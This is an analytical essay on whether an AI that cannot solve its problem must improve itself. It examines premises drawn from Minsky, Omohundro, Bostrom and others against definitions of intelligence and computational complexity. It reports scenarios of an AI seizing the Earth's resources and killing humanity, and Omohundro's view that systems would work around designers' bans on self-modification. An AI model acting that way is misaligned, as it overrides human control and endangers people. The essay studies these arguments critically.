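# Does an AI system that cannot solve its problem have to improve itself?

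## The argument and its premises

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. One argument in the field holds that a system which cannot solve a problem its goal depends on will have to make itself more intelligent, whether or not anyone wants it to. A similar, older thought experiment is attributed to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, though the Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it "possibly originates" with him. In it, a program with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, might find its computers too weak and take over the Earth's resources to build stronger ones. *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a larger version, in which the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware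 and exterminates humanity in the process.

Minsky's machine acquires resources, which is not the same as making itself more intelligent. If the program checks a billion candidate proofs a second and seizes enough computers to check a trillion, it can do in a day what would have taken nearly three years. But it still searches the same way, and if its method never generates the right kind of proof, the extra computers won't help it find one. Yudkowsky distinguished the two in his list of subgoals that many different AI systems would share. He put self-enhancement among those "to work with" and the conversion of human bodies into computing hardware among those "to avoid".

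### Goals, capability and self-improvement

A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental subgoal* is something it pursues only because it helps achieve a final goal. The Riemann story depends on this difference. Yudkowsky argued that in a well-designed system, the proof would be a subgoal serving some final goal, such as fulfilling people's requests, and that a plan that kills the people who made the request would defeat that final goal. He compared such a plan to putting on shoes before socks. A system could still make that mistake if it did not look far enough ahead. Otherwise, the catastrophe requires a machine that has the proof as a final goal, perhaps its only one.

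A *convergent instrumental goal* is a subgoal that would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The standard statement of the idea is the "instrumental convergence thesis" in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, certain intermediate achievements would make an agent more likely to succeed at almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's human example is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone values filing one for its own sake, but it prevents trouble that would get in the way of most other things a person wants.

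*Capability* means what a system can do with stated resources, such as time, computing power and information. The resources matter because a program that fails at a task in an hour may succeed in a month without having changed. *Self-improvement* means a lasting change that a system makes to its own software, hardware or learned parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and that raises its performance across many tasks. It also includes building a successor to take over the goal.

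Seizing computers can count as either acquiring resources or self-improvement, depending on what the machine does with them afterwards. If Minsky's machine borrows a supercomputer for one long calculation and then returns it, it has acquired a resource. But if it permanently builds the supercomputer into itself and does better at many tasks as a result, it has improved itself in the sense just given, even though its methods of reasoning haven't changed. Bostrom treats cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources as separate convergent goals, but he also notes that more computing resources would let a superintelligence run faster and for longer.

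### From Good to Bostrom

The idea that machines might improve machines came before the idea that they would have a motive to do so. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

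Good moves from what the machine *could* do to what *would* happen, and the passage doesn't explain why the machine would do it. Perhaps he assumed that people would put it to work designing better machines, since he called it the last invention that humanity need ever make. Either way, his machine starts out ahead of every human designer and is not facing a problem it cannot solve.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system would have a motive to improve itself. He considered a system that foresees the consequences of its actions and takes those most likely to meet its goals. Such a system can change its own software or physical structure. Many changes would do harm, but some would let it reach its goals more effectively over its entire future. Because these changes last, their benefits can be huge, so he concluded that systems will be "highly motivated"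 to find them. In a talk on the paper, with a transcript posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster within its domain, "is going to have better performance forever".

This reason applies even when the system is not stuck. Suppose an hour of computing would find a change that saves a chess program, Omohundro's favourite example, one second per game. After 3,600 games, the change would have saved as much time as it took to find. If the program is likely to play millions of games, the change is worth making even if the program already wins every game. The decision depends on how long the benefit will accumulate, not on whether the program has failed at a particular task.

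Omohundro described the pressure to self-improve as harder to resist in his talk than in his paper. The paper's abstract defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for designers to counteract them. In the talk, he said a designer might bar a system from its own machine code or give it something like a revulsion to changing itself. He expected a sufficiently intelligent system to treat either measure as another problem to solve, for instance by building a separate agent to run the improved computations, and he called the attempt to keep such systems from improving themselves "really a hopeless task". This prediction applies only if changing itself does in fact serve the system's goals. He also mentioned that the human self-improvement industry was worth $8 billion, but that is weak evidence for a claim about machines.

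Bostrom's version is shorter and does not depend on permanence. He argued that better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, so one would expect cognitive enhancement to emerge as an instrumental goal "for many types of intelligent agent". He allowed exceptions, such as an agent that can get reliable expert advice. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reduces the argument to a single sentence, that an agent which improves itself becomes better at achieving its end goal, and notes that there are exceptions where other agents respond to what they know of its goals.

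Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon combined Good's point about ability with Omohundro's point about motive in a 2012 passage that Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. They wrote that once people build an AI that designs AI better than they do, the instrumental goal of self-improvement "may motivate a positive feedback loop of self-enhancement". In their account, the machine's skill at AI design starts the loop. None of these writers makes the pressure to improve depend on the system having tried and failed to solve a problem.

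### Five premises

The argument from failure is therefore a different argument, and it deserves its own name. The *shortfall argument* holds that a system unable to solve a problem its goal requires must adopt self-improvement as a subgoal. It has five premises:

1. The system's goal requires solving some problem X.
2. The system cannot solve X at its present capability.
3. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, so the system must become more intelligent to solve X.
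4. The system can make itself more intelligent, and knows that it can.
5. A system pursuing a goal adopts the means the goal requires.

From these it follows, or seems to, that the system will adopt self-improvement as a subgoal.

The five premises reconstruct, step by step, an argument that usually appears in a looser form. Similar arguments are in print, including one in Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 paper *Goedel Machines*. The paper describes a theoretical program that may rewrite its own code, including its utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes), once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement by its present standards. Schmidhuber suggested that such a machine, faced with a hard problem, might prove that spending ten years building faster hardware will increase its expected reward. As in the argument reconstructed here, the machine would upgrade before solving its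 problem. But it would do so only if it found the proof, and Schmidhuber claims only that it might.

A remark by Yudkowsky comes closer still. He was discussing a seed AI, meaning an AI designed to improve itself, at a stage when it could already do damage in the world but was not yet intelligent enough to avoid blunders. He wrote that such a system can put off acting for hours, weeks or years "until software or hardware improvement catches up with the problem". The problem is beyond the system's current ability, and better software is the remedy. But Yudkowsky presents the delay as a cautious choice, and a seed AI already aims to improve itself, so the difficulty only gives it a reason to wait until it has improved.

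The goal of Minsky's machine is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so premise 1 holds trivially, with the proof as X. Premise 2 is less clear, because "cannot" might mean that the machine would not find a proof however long it ran, that it would not find one by some deadline, or only that it has not found one yet. The machine's method is at fault only in the first case. In the second, more time or more computers could be enough, and in the third, the machine may find a proof without any change. A machine that has searched for a year without success may be unable to tell which case it is in.

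Premise 3 introduces intelligence, which the first two premises do not mention. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, then a machine that becomes able to prove the hypothesis must by definition have become more intelligent. Bostrom's working definition, which is slightly different, is skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. On that definition, the premise is a claim about what proving the hypothesis requires, and it could be false.

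Premise 4 contains two claims, one about ability and one about knowledge. Good's reasoning would support the claim about ability for a machine that surpasses every human designer, but not for a machine of ordinary powers that is stuck. As for knowledge, a system that does not know it can change itself will not plan to, however useful the change would be. Omohundro answered that systems without good models of themselves would be strongly motivated to create them, which makes self-knowledge a further subgoal that the system must reach first.

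Premise 5 is the only one about motivation, and the argument does not work without it. The argument can seem to apply to systems of any design because this premise assumes only that the system is pursuing something, whatever its goal or architecture.

Omohundro's argument and the shortfall argument can apply to different systems. A system with one problem left to solve and nothing to do afterwards gains little from a change whose benefits come over a long future, so Omohundro's argument has little force for it. If it cannot solve that problem, though, the shortfall argument applies in full. For a system that succeeds at everything it tries and expects to go on working for centuries, Omohundro's argument applies and the shortfall argument does not. Evidence for one argument is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

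### What "forced" can mean

People who accept the shortfall argument may say that the system is forced to, has to or must improve itself. These words can express at least four claims. Self-improvement may be *necessary*, meaning that it is the only possible way to reach the goal. It may be *best*, meaning that it is the best option given everything the system cares about. There may be *some reason* for it, meaning that it would help somewhat. Or it may be *likely*, meaning that systems in this position will usually do it.

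Consider a system that has until Friday evening to produce a national railway timetable. It is Monday evening, and the search would take 21 days on the system's own computer. The system could retrain itself to be a better planner in general, which would take most of the week and give it, say, a one in three chance of finishing in time. Or it could rent 20 more computers of the same kind and finish in about a day, if the search divides evenly among the 21 machines.

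The system has some reason to retrain itself, because retraining gives it a one-in-three chance of meeting a deadline that it will certainly miss if it carries on as it is. But retraining is not necessary, because renting computers would also work, and it is not best, because renting is far more reliable. Nor is it likely, at least if the system compares its options before acting. It is therefore right to say that this system "has an incentive to improve itself", but wrong to say that it has to, whether that means retraining is necessary, best or likely.

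Other versions of the story show how the remaining claims differ. Without the rented computers, retraining may be the only way to meet the deadline. It could still be a bad choice, for instance if a failed attempt would ruin a system that also has to produce next year's timetable. In another version, if the developers had trained the system to rework its own planning methods before every task, it would probably do so this week too, out of something like habit, whether or not that helped.

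The founders of the subject mostly make the two weaker kinds of claim. Bostrom argues that certain achievements would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goals (some reason), so many agents are likely to pursue them (likely). He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Omohundro makes much bolder claims about likelihood, but he too argues from the benefit of self-improvement, never from its being the only way forward.

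The shortfall argument needs more than this, as premise 5 shows. If the premise is read with "necessary", it is close to a truism, because a system that will not take the only means to its goal has in effect given up the goal or ranks something above it. If it is read with "best", it describes any system that chooses well. If it is read with "some reason", it is false, because the railway system has some reason to retrain itself but rents computers instead. So "must" in premise 3 has to mean that greater intelligence is the only way to solve X, or at least the best one, and the general usefulness of intelligence does not establish that for any particular X. Yudkowsky expected self-enhancement to appear in many kinds of AI system, but he made the same point about convergence. He called the fact that a subgoal is convergent "merely an interesting fact about configuration space", the space of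 possible goal systems, and said it gave the subgoal no "magical powers" over any particular system.

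## What intelligence means when it is defined as problem solving

Premise 3 of the shortfall argument is that intelligence is problem solving, so a system stuck on X must become more intelligent. Whether this follows depends on the definition of intelligence. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang mentions a survey that found hundreds of definitions. Five of them cover the main options, and they differ on whether a system that becomes able to solve X has thereby become more intelligent.

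A simple theorem prover illustrates the disagreement. Suppose it lists every possible proof in order of length and checks each one, and that each extra step multiplies the number of candidates by ten. In an hour, it checks all the proofs of up to 12 steps, so it fails to prove theorem X, whose shortest proof has 14. Given a week, it finds that proof without any change to its code, because checking all the proofs of up to 14 steps takes about 100 hours. It would still fail on a theorem whose shortest proof has 15 steps, which would take about 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

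### Solving problems with limited resources

Minsky defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", and Omohundro (2011), in *What is intelligence?*, defined it as "the ability to solve problems using limited resources". Under these *problem-solving definitions*, being more intelligent means being able to solve more, or harder, problems. Omohundro had in mind precisely specified tasks, such as proving theorems, writing programs and designing faster hardware. He included the limit on resources because many tasks that seem to call for intelligence become easy with unlimited computation. For example, the prover's method is very crude, but given unlimited time it would find a proof of every statement that has one.

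Ability in this sense is a curve rather than a single number, because a system can solve more problems when it has more time. Giving the prover a week instead of an hour moves it along its curve but doesn't change the curve. The prover has now solved X, but it is no more intelligent than before, because it could always prove X in a week and still cannot prove it in an hour.

If the prover learned a better search method that skipped hopeless branches, so that each step multiplied the candidates by five instead of ten, it would find the proof of X in under half a minute. That would be a real gain in intelligence by Omohundro's definition.

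Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose someone gives the prover the 14-step proof and it stores a copy, so that it can now prove X at once. If intelligence is the number of problems a system can solve within the limit, the prover's intelligence has gone up by one, but few people would call it cleverer for storing one proof. Omohundro offers no way to weigh one problem against another, so his definition doesn't settle whether the prover has become more intelligent.

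### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, did propose a way to weigh problems. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and reduced what they had in common to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment here can be a game, a test, a puzzle or a whole world. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

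$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- Υ (capital upsilon) is the agent's score, its universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, which is simply a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- μ is one environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
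- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them.
- 2 to the power of minus K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

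The agent's score is therefore the sum of its expected rewards in every possible environment, with simple environments counting for far more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58, but people prefer the simpler rule of adding 2.

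With these weights, a system can learn to solve X and hardly change its score. If the environment that rewards a proof of X takes only 100 bits to describe, going from certain failure to certain success there adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, apart from any gains the new skill brings in other environments. A system can also raise its score a great deal and still fail at X. If its expected reward rises by 0.01 in an environment of only 10 bits, its score rises by about 10²⁵ times as much, and it may be no nearer to a proof. Legg and Hutter's example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It played chess superbly, but they rank it below a very simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats those actions.

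Under Legg and Hutter's definition, unlike Omohundro's, extra time alone makes the prover more intelligent. Their formula has no term for computing time, and they call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. Time still affects the score, though, because a prover that must answer after an hour and one that may take a week follow different rules for turning a question into an answer, even if they run the same code. The slower one earns more reward on X and on every other theorem whose shortest proof has 13 or 14 steps, so its score is slightly higher.

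Legg and Hutter accept an even stranger consequence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a giant table. They replied that if such a machine did well across a huge range of problems, they would not care how it did so. But they do not accept that success at one task shows intelligence. In one of their examples, a player faces a row of ten-dollar notes and wins each note by saying "Yes", until the thirteenth, when "Yes" gets the player shot. Someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say "No" and live, which Legg and Hutter attribute to luck. A prover that tried its candidates in random order could be lucky in the same way, failing one day and succeeding the next.

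The formula has known weaknesses as a measure. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes a practical test hard to build. The ranking of two agents can also depend on which computer defines the length of a program, although Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. This objection matters for premise 3 because the weights determine how much solving X counts towards intelligence. If X had nearly all the weight, intelligence would consist almost entirely of solving X and the premise would be true automatically, but with Legg and Hutter's weights,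 solving X makes almost no difference.

### Reasoning, learning and adapting

Bostrom defines intelligence by how well a system predicts and plans, and a week of checking proofs does not make the prover better at either. He adds that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain. Such an agent might be brilliant at everything except problems like X. Learning a technique for X would fill that gap without making the agent a better planner in general.

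The reverse is possible too. If an agent's probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that is sure to lose it money. Correcting the probabilities makes the agent more rational, but Bostrom points out that the agent may gain little from this if it never bets. This kind of increase in intelligence would not help with X either, unless the proof depended on it.

The sharpest separation between intelligence and what a system can solve comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. In outline, each task contributes

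$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

to the system's intelligence, and the result is an average over the tasks in the range. *Priors* are how much of the solution the system already contains at the start. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives in training. *Generalization difficulty* is how far a good solution has to go beyond whatever would have been enough during training.

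Chollet's formal model separates the learner from what it produces. During training, the learner faces a series of situations, receives feedback and updates itself, and at each step it generates a "skill program" for the task. During evaluation, the last skill program runs without the learner. If the learner is an algorithm that trains neural networks to play a game, the skill program is the finished network.

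If a system fails to prove theorem X, trains on thousands of other theorems and then proves it, the system has used its intelligence to gain a new skill program. Its intelligence has not risen, because the same learner produced the program with the same efficiency. Chollet compares a fast learner that needs ten steps to learn a task with a slow one that needs a hundred. Both end up able to do the task, but the fast one was more intelligent throughout.

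Training data can also produce skill with very little intelligence. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. An engineer can produce skill more directly by writing the solution into the program. Chollet says such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. In his formula, if the solution to X is in the system from the start, the generalization difficulty is zero and X adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence. The prover with the stored proof therefore gains nothing under this formula, though it gained a point under a simple count of solved problems.

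A system becomes more intelligent in Chollet's sense if it changes how it learns so that it needs fewer examples. It could still fail to solve X if there are no examples to learn from. Premise 3 comes closest to being true when no amount of training would enable the system to solve X. X then contributes nothing to the average, and a change to the learner that makes X solvable with training raises the score, provided that X is in the chosen range and nobody has built the answer into the system.

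Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that his abstract-puzzle benchmarks may measure aptitude for such puzzles. Psychologists distinguished learning from what one has learned long before Chollet, and neither objection removes that distinction. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) singles out Herbert Woodrow's old phrase for intelligence, "the capacity to acquire capacity", because it shifts attention from results to the process behind them.

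*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) keeps both notions by treating the useful structure a system has built up as a stock, and the amount it gains per unit of energy spent on learning as a flow. A system that no longer learns has a flow of zero, but it still has its stock, so its intelligence is not zero. A system that has learned to prove X is more intelligent than before when judged by its stock, though its flow may be unchanged, or lower if it now learns more slowly.

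Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of a system to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited processing power, and tasks can arrive at any moment, with deadlines, and be of kinds it doesn't know. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, however large. He observes that people do not usually regard exhaustive search as intelligent, even when it solves a problem perfectly. By that standard, the prover is not intelligent, whether it runs for an hour or a week.

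Wang treats adaptation as an attempt, so a system that adjusts to its past experience is adapting even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes it perform worse. Solving or failing to solve X therefore doesn't prove that a system is more or less intelligent. Wang's own system, NARS, has mostly built-in rules of inference, but it starts with almost no skills and gets its beliefs and skills mostly from experience. If NARS failed at a problem in March and solved it in June, the likely explanation would be what it had learned in between. To become more intelligent, it would have to take in knowledge in more forms, reorganise it in more complicated ways or adapt more efficiently.

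### A trivial reading and a substantive one

These definitions leave premise 3 with two possible readings, and neither gives the shortfall argument what it needs.

On the *trivial reading*, any gain in what a system can solve counts as more intelligence. This makes the premise nearly true by definition, because a system that goes from failing at X to solving it has gained at least X. But the premise then places no limits on how the gain comes about, so a week of computing time, a stored proof, a lucky guess and a complete redesign of the search method all count equally. The trivial reading also explains nothing. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) observes that "intelligence" can refer to observed behaviour or to an inner capacity, and that it is tempting but circular to infer the capacity from the behaviour and then use it to explain the behaviour. He compares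 this to Molière's joke about a sleeping potion that works because of its "dormitive principle". It is circular in the same way to say that the prover found the proof because it had become more intelligent, when "more intelligent" only means that it found the proof.

On the *substantive reading*, intelligence is a general capacity inside the system, such as skill at planning or efficiency at learning. Premise 3 then claims that the system cannot solve X unless that capacity grows. This is false for the prover, which needed only time. It is also false for a system that can learn to solve X with its existing learning ability, and for Bostrom's superintelligence with a gap in one domain.

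For some problems, though, the substantive reading is plausible. For example, suppose a theorem prover has no rule for mathematical induction, the usual way of proving a statement about all the whole numbers. It will never prove some of those statements, however long it runs. Adding the rule would let it prove a whole family of theorems, which is a fairly general gain, at least within mathematics. So premise 3 can be true of a particular X, but one has to examine that X and the system to find out, because the definition of intelligence doesn't settle it.

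The argument seems stronger than this because the word "intelligent" can change its meaning partway through. Premise 3 is hard to deny because readers naturally take the word in its trivial sense. But the conclusion is about self-improvement, which has to help across many tasks, so it uses the substantive sense, and nothing in the premises connects the two. If the word keeps its trivial sense throughout, the argument shows only that a system pursuing X will adopt the subgoal of becoming able to solve X. That is true even of a chess program looking for its next move, and it is no cause for alarm. If the word keeps its substantive sense throughout, the argument is valid, but premise 3 is false in many cases.

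Wang draws a similar distinction when he discusses predictions of superintelligence. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, he thinks machines may well overtake people, because technical progress keeps enlarging their set while the human set stays roughly the same. If intelligence is a set of principles of thought, a machine that follows them may solve more problems than we can, but it will not have a higher kind of intelligence. He thinks we cannot meaningfully discuss AI that improves its own intelligence until someone gives "improving intelligence" a reasonably clear interpretation.

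### Is problem-solving ability one quantity?

A defender of the argument could reply that the two meanings go together in practice. If a system's abilities at different kinds of problem tend to rise and fall together, then a system that needs to do better at X probably needs more general ability, and premise 3 is a good approximation even on the substantive reading.

Critics object that problem-solving ability is not one quantity, so there may be no general ability to increase. Bruiger thinks it may be a mistake to merge different skills into one capacity, because skill at one kind of problem does not transfer equally well to all others. He adds that solving problems and finding problems worth solving are different skills. Psychologists have long disagreed about how many abilities are involved. Legg and Hutter report that Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary mental abilities, including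 verbal comprehension, spatial visualisation and reasoning, while J. P. Guilford's scheme had 120 categories and later 150.

The best evidence that intelligence is a single quantity is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman attributed this correlation to a general factor that he called *g*. Omohundro cites John Carroll's survey of the research, which identified 69 narrow abilities but attributed 55% of the variance in mental tests to a common factor. A general factor is compatible with many narrow abilities, because it can sit at the top of a hierarchy with the more specialised abilities below it. For people, then, it makes sense to speak of general ability, and someone with more of it will probably do better on an unfamiliar test.

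That does not yet establish premise 3. A factor that accounts for 55% of the variance leaves 45% for narrower abilities and measurement error, and a particular failure may come from these. The correlation also comes from comparing different people, so it does not show that someone who gets better at one task must have improved at the rest. Learning a list of words, for example, may raise a vocabulary score without making anyone better at number series. Bruiger reports that some critics go further and argue that the only evidence for *g* is the set of correlations it is supposed to explain.

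Chollet accepts the correlation but compares it to physical fitness. People's results in sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball would correlate, and we would find a general factor for fitness, but even a very fit person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar gaps. People are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route that visits every point on a small map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a computer following one of the simplest rules, which is to go to the farthest remaining point each time. Someone who fails at that task needs to learn the rule and doesn't need a higher *g*.

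We have even less reason to expect the correlation in machines. Wang explains that a test of problem solving can indirectly test learning in people because their inborn abilities are much alike, so whoever solves more problems has probably learned better. But a developer can build or train a computer system to do well only on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter describe one that combines separate algorithms for shape patterns, number series and verbal analogies, and that might earn a respectable score but be nearly useless at anything else. Chess is another example. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, listed the abilities people use to play it, including planning, means-ends analysis and several kinds of learning. Chollet notes that Deep Blue won without them, using shortcuts that led to nothing beyond similar board games.

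According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible problem. No system can therefore be better at solving problems in general unless the definition limits which problems count or weights them. Legg and Hutter weight problems by simplicity, whereas Chollet restricts them to tasks that matter to people. A system could become more intelligent by one of these standards and not by the other.

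Scores might still correlate across AI systems that developers build in similar ways. If one company trains a model with ten times as much data and computing power as another, its model may well do better at mathematics, translation and programming alike, and a statistician would find a general factor. But that factor would reflect how much each developer had invested, and would not show whether a model stuck on a proof lacked general ability or just needed a single lemma or another hundred hours.

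## Whether a limited system could improve itself, and whether that would solve its problem

According to premise 4, the stuck system can make itself more intelligent and knows that it can. Even if it can, this will get it past X only if a lack of intelligence was what held it back. Problems are hard for several different reasons:

- No algorithm exists. For example, no program can determine, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem, and its impossibility follows from Alan Turing's work of 1936.
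- Every known method takes exponential time, which means that each item added to the problem multiplies the work.
- A fact is missing. However well a system reasons, it cannot work out which of two identical boxes contains a ring if it has no evidence about either.
- A physical means is missing. A system with a perfect plan for a bridge still needs steel.
- The system lacks a method that a better reasoner would find, such as a rule for mathematical induction.

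Only the last of these is plainly a shortage of intelligence. Good reasoning helps with missing facts and materials, but only up to a point. Suppose one coin among 27 is heavier than the rest, and the only instrument is a balance. Comparing the coins in pairs can take 13 weighings. Splitting them into three groups of nine, then three groups of three, reduces that to three weighings, but nobody can find the coin without weighing anything.

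The halting problem also limits intelligence less than it seems to, because it rules out only a method that works for every program. People can often tell whether a particular program will stop. One can write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops only if it finds one. Whether that program ever stops is the question Minsky's machine has to answer, and a good enough mathematician might settle it.

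### Speed and insight

Problems that take exponential time by every known method are harder to classify, because there may be a faster method that nobody has found. In the subset sum problem, for example, the task is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a given target. With 80 numbers, each either included or left out, there are 2⁸⁰ selections to check, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A computer that checks a billion a second would need 38 million years.

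A computer 1,000 times faster would still need 38,000 years. Each extra number doubles the work, and 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰, so the faster machine can handle only about ten more numbers in the same time. The same speedup adds only about ten choices to any exhaustive search over yes-or-no choices, however many it starts with.

In 1974, Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni found a much faster method. *Faster Space-Efficient Algorithms for Subset Sum, k-Sum and Related Problems* (2016) describes how it splits the list into two halves and stores the sum of every possible selection from each half. With 80 numbers, each half has 40 and gives 2⁴⁰ sums, or about a trillion. The method then subtracts each sum in the first half from the target and looks for the difference among the sums from the second half. This cuts roughly 2⁸⁰ steps to roughly 2⁴⁰, ignoring smaller factors for sorting and searching. At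 a billion steps a second, 2⁴⁰ steps take 18 minutes.

Achieving the same gain through speed alone would take a computer a trillion times faster. The new method also makes speed more valuable, because a machine a thousand times faster can now handle about 20 more numbers instead of ten. The method has to store about a trillion sums, but Richard Schroeppel and Adi Shamir later reduced the storage to about 2²⁰, or a million, without making it much slower. *Space–Time Tradeoffs for Subset Sum* (2013) calls Horowitz and Sahni's idea "simple yet powerful". Without that idea, a system would have had no realistic way to solve the 80-number problem on any computer it could hope to acquire, although the idea takes only a paragraph to explain.

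Faster hardware helps far more when a problem's difficulty grows slowly as it gets larger. Hall (2007) estimated in *Self-improving AI* that a human-level AI on hardware 1,000 times faster could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. The same increase in speed lets an exhaustive search for a subset sum handle only ten more numbers in the same time. A system that can't solve X therefore can't predict the benefit of faster hardware until it knows how the difficulty of X grows.

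### McDermott's objection from complexity

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, used this kind of difficulty to argue against an intelligence explosion. He was responding to *The Singularity* (2010), in which the philosopher David Chalmers argued that people would probably produce human-level AI by an "extendible method", one they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Writing better programs and improving learning algorithms are extendible in this sense, but Chalmers notes that biological reproduction is not, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

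McDermott's objection depends on an open question. Subset sum belongs to a large family of problems called NP-complete. A proposed solution to one of these problems is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ. A polynomial-time method for any one of these problems would give such a method for all of them. Most experts believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. McDermott argued that if they are right, there is no extendible method. In his formal version, each improved program must solve in polynomial time every solvable problem of a given size in an NP-complete class, and the size grows with each improvement.

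Muehlhauser and Salamon replied in 2012 that an intelligence explosion doesn't require this. They agreed that P ≠ NP is probably true, but said that a program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve all those problems either. Muehlhauser wrote that he sent McDermott the reply and McDermott agreed with it.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the same case in more detail. Complexity results usually describe the worst case and assume an exact answer, but typical cases may be much easier, and a near-perfect answer is often good enough. For example, the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. This is very hard in the worst case, yet people have solved instances with as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

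This defends Chalmers well, but not the shortfall argument. Machines doing better than people at most things is enough for an intelligence explosion, whichever problems remain unsolved. The system in the shortfall argument, however, has to solve X. If X is to find a route within 1% of the shortest, the near-perfect tour solves it and the system was never stuck. But if X is to find the shortest route through all 1,904,711 cities and prove that it is the shortest, a system could become far better than any person at planning routes and still fail.

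### Designing a better mind is also a problem

A system that tries to improve itself in order to solve X takes on a second problem, designing a more capable system, and whatever limits it on X may limit it there too. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a sceptical forum post, asks how we know that a given level of intelligence can handle its own complexity, when many people can't handle the complexity of a worm's brain. A commenter added that designing circuits and managing memory both involve problems at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Another pointed out that hardware and software have still improved quickly, presumably because engineers only need to find a better circuit, not the best possible one.

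Self-improvement can help only if it is easier for the system than solving X, and whether it is easier can depend on small details. The theorem prover from the previous section checks all proofs of up to 12 steps in an hour, and each further step multiplies the work by ten. Suppose X is now a theorem whose shortest proof has 18 steps. The prover would need a million hours, or about 114 years. If a rewrite of its code reduced the options at each step from ten to five, it would find the proof in about four hours.

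The prover would have to find that rewrite first, and it can only search exhaustively. Suppose the shortest rewrite that works is ten instructions long, with ten options for each instruction. That makes ten billion candidates, each of which the prover has to test on some sample theorems. If each test takes a hundredth of a second, trying all the candidates takes about three years, and self-improvement is a much faster way to X. If each test takes a full second, trying them all takes 317 years, and the prover would do better to keep looking for the proof.

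Self-improvement is easier in some ways than a problem like X. There are probably many ways to improve a theorem prover, but perhaps only a few proofs of a given theorem. A small improvement is also useful, unlike half a proof, and can help the system find the next improvement. The system can measure its progress by running tests. And if its developers produced it by a method that can be extended, such as training on data, it may be able to improve itself without any new idea, by repeating the training with more data.

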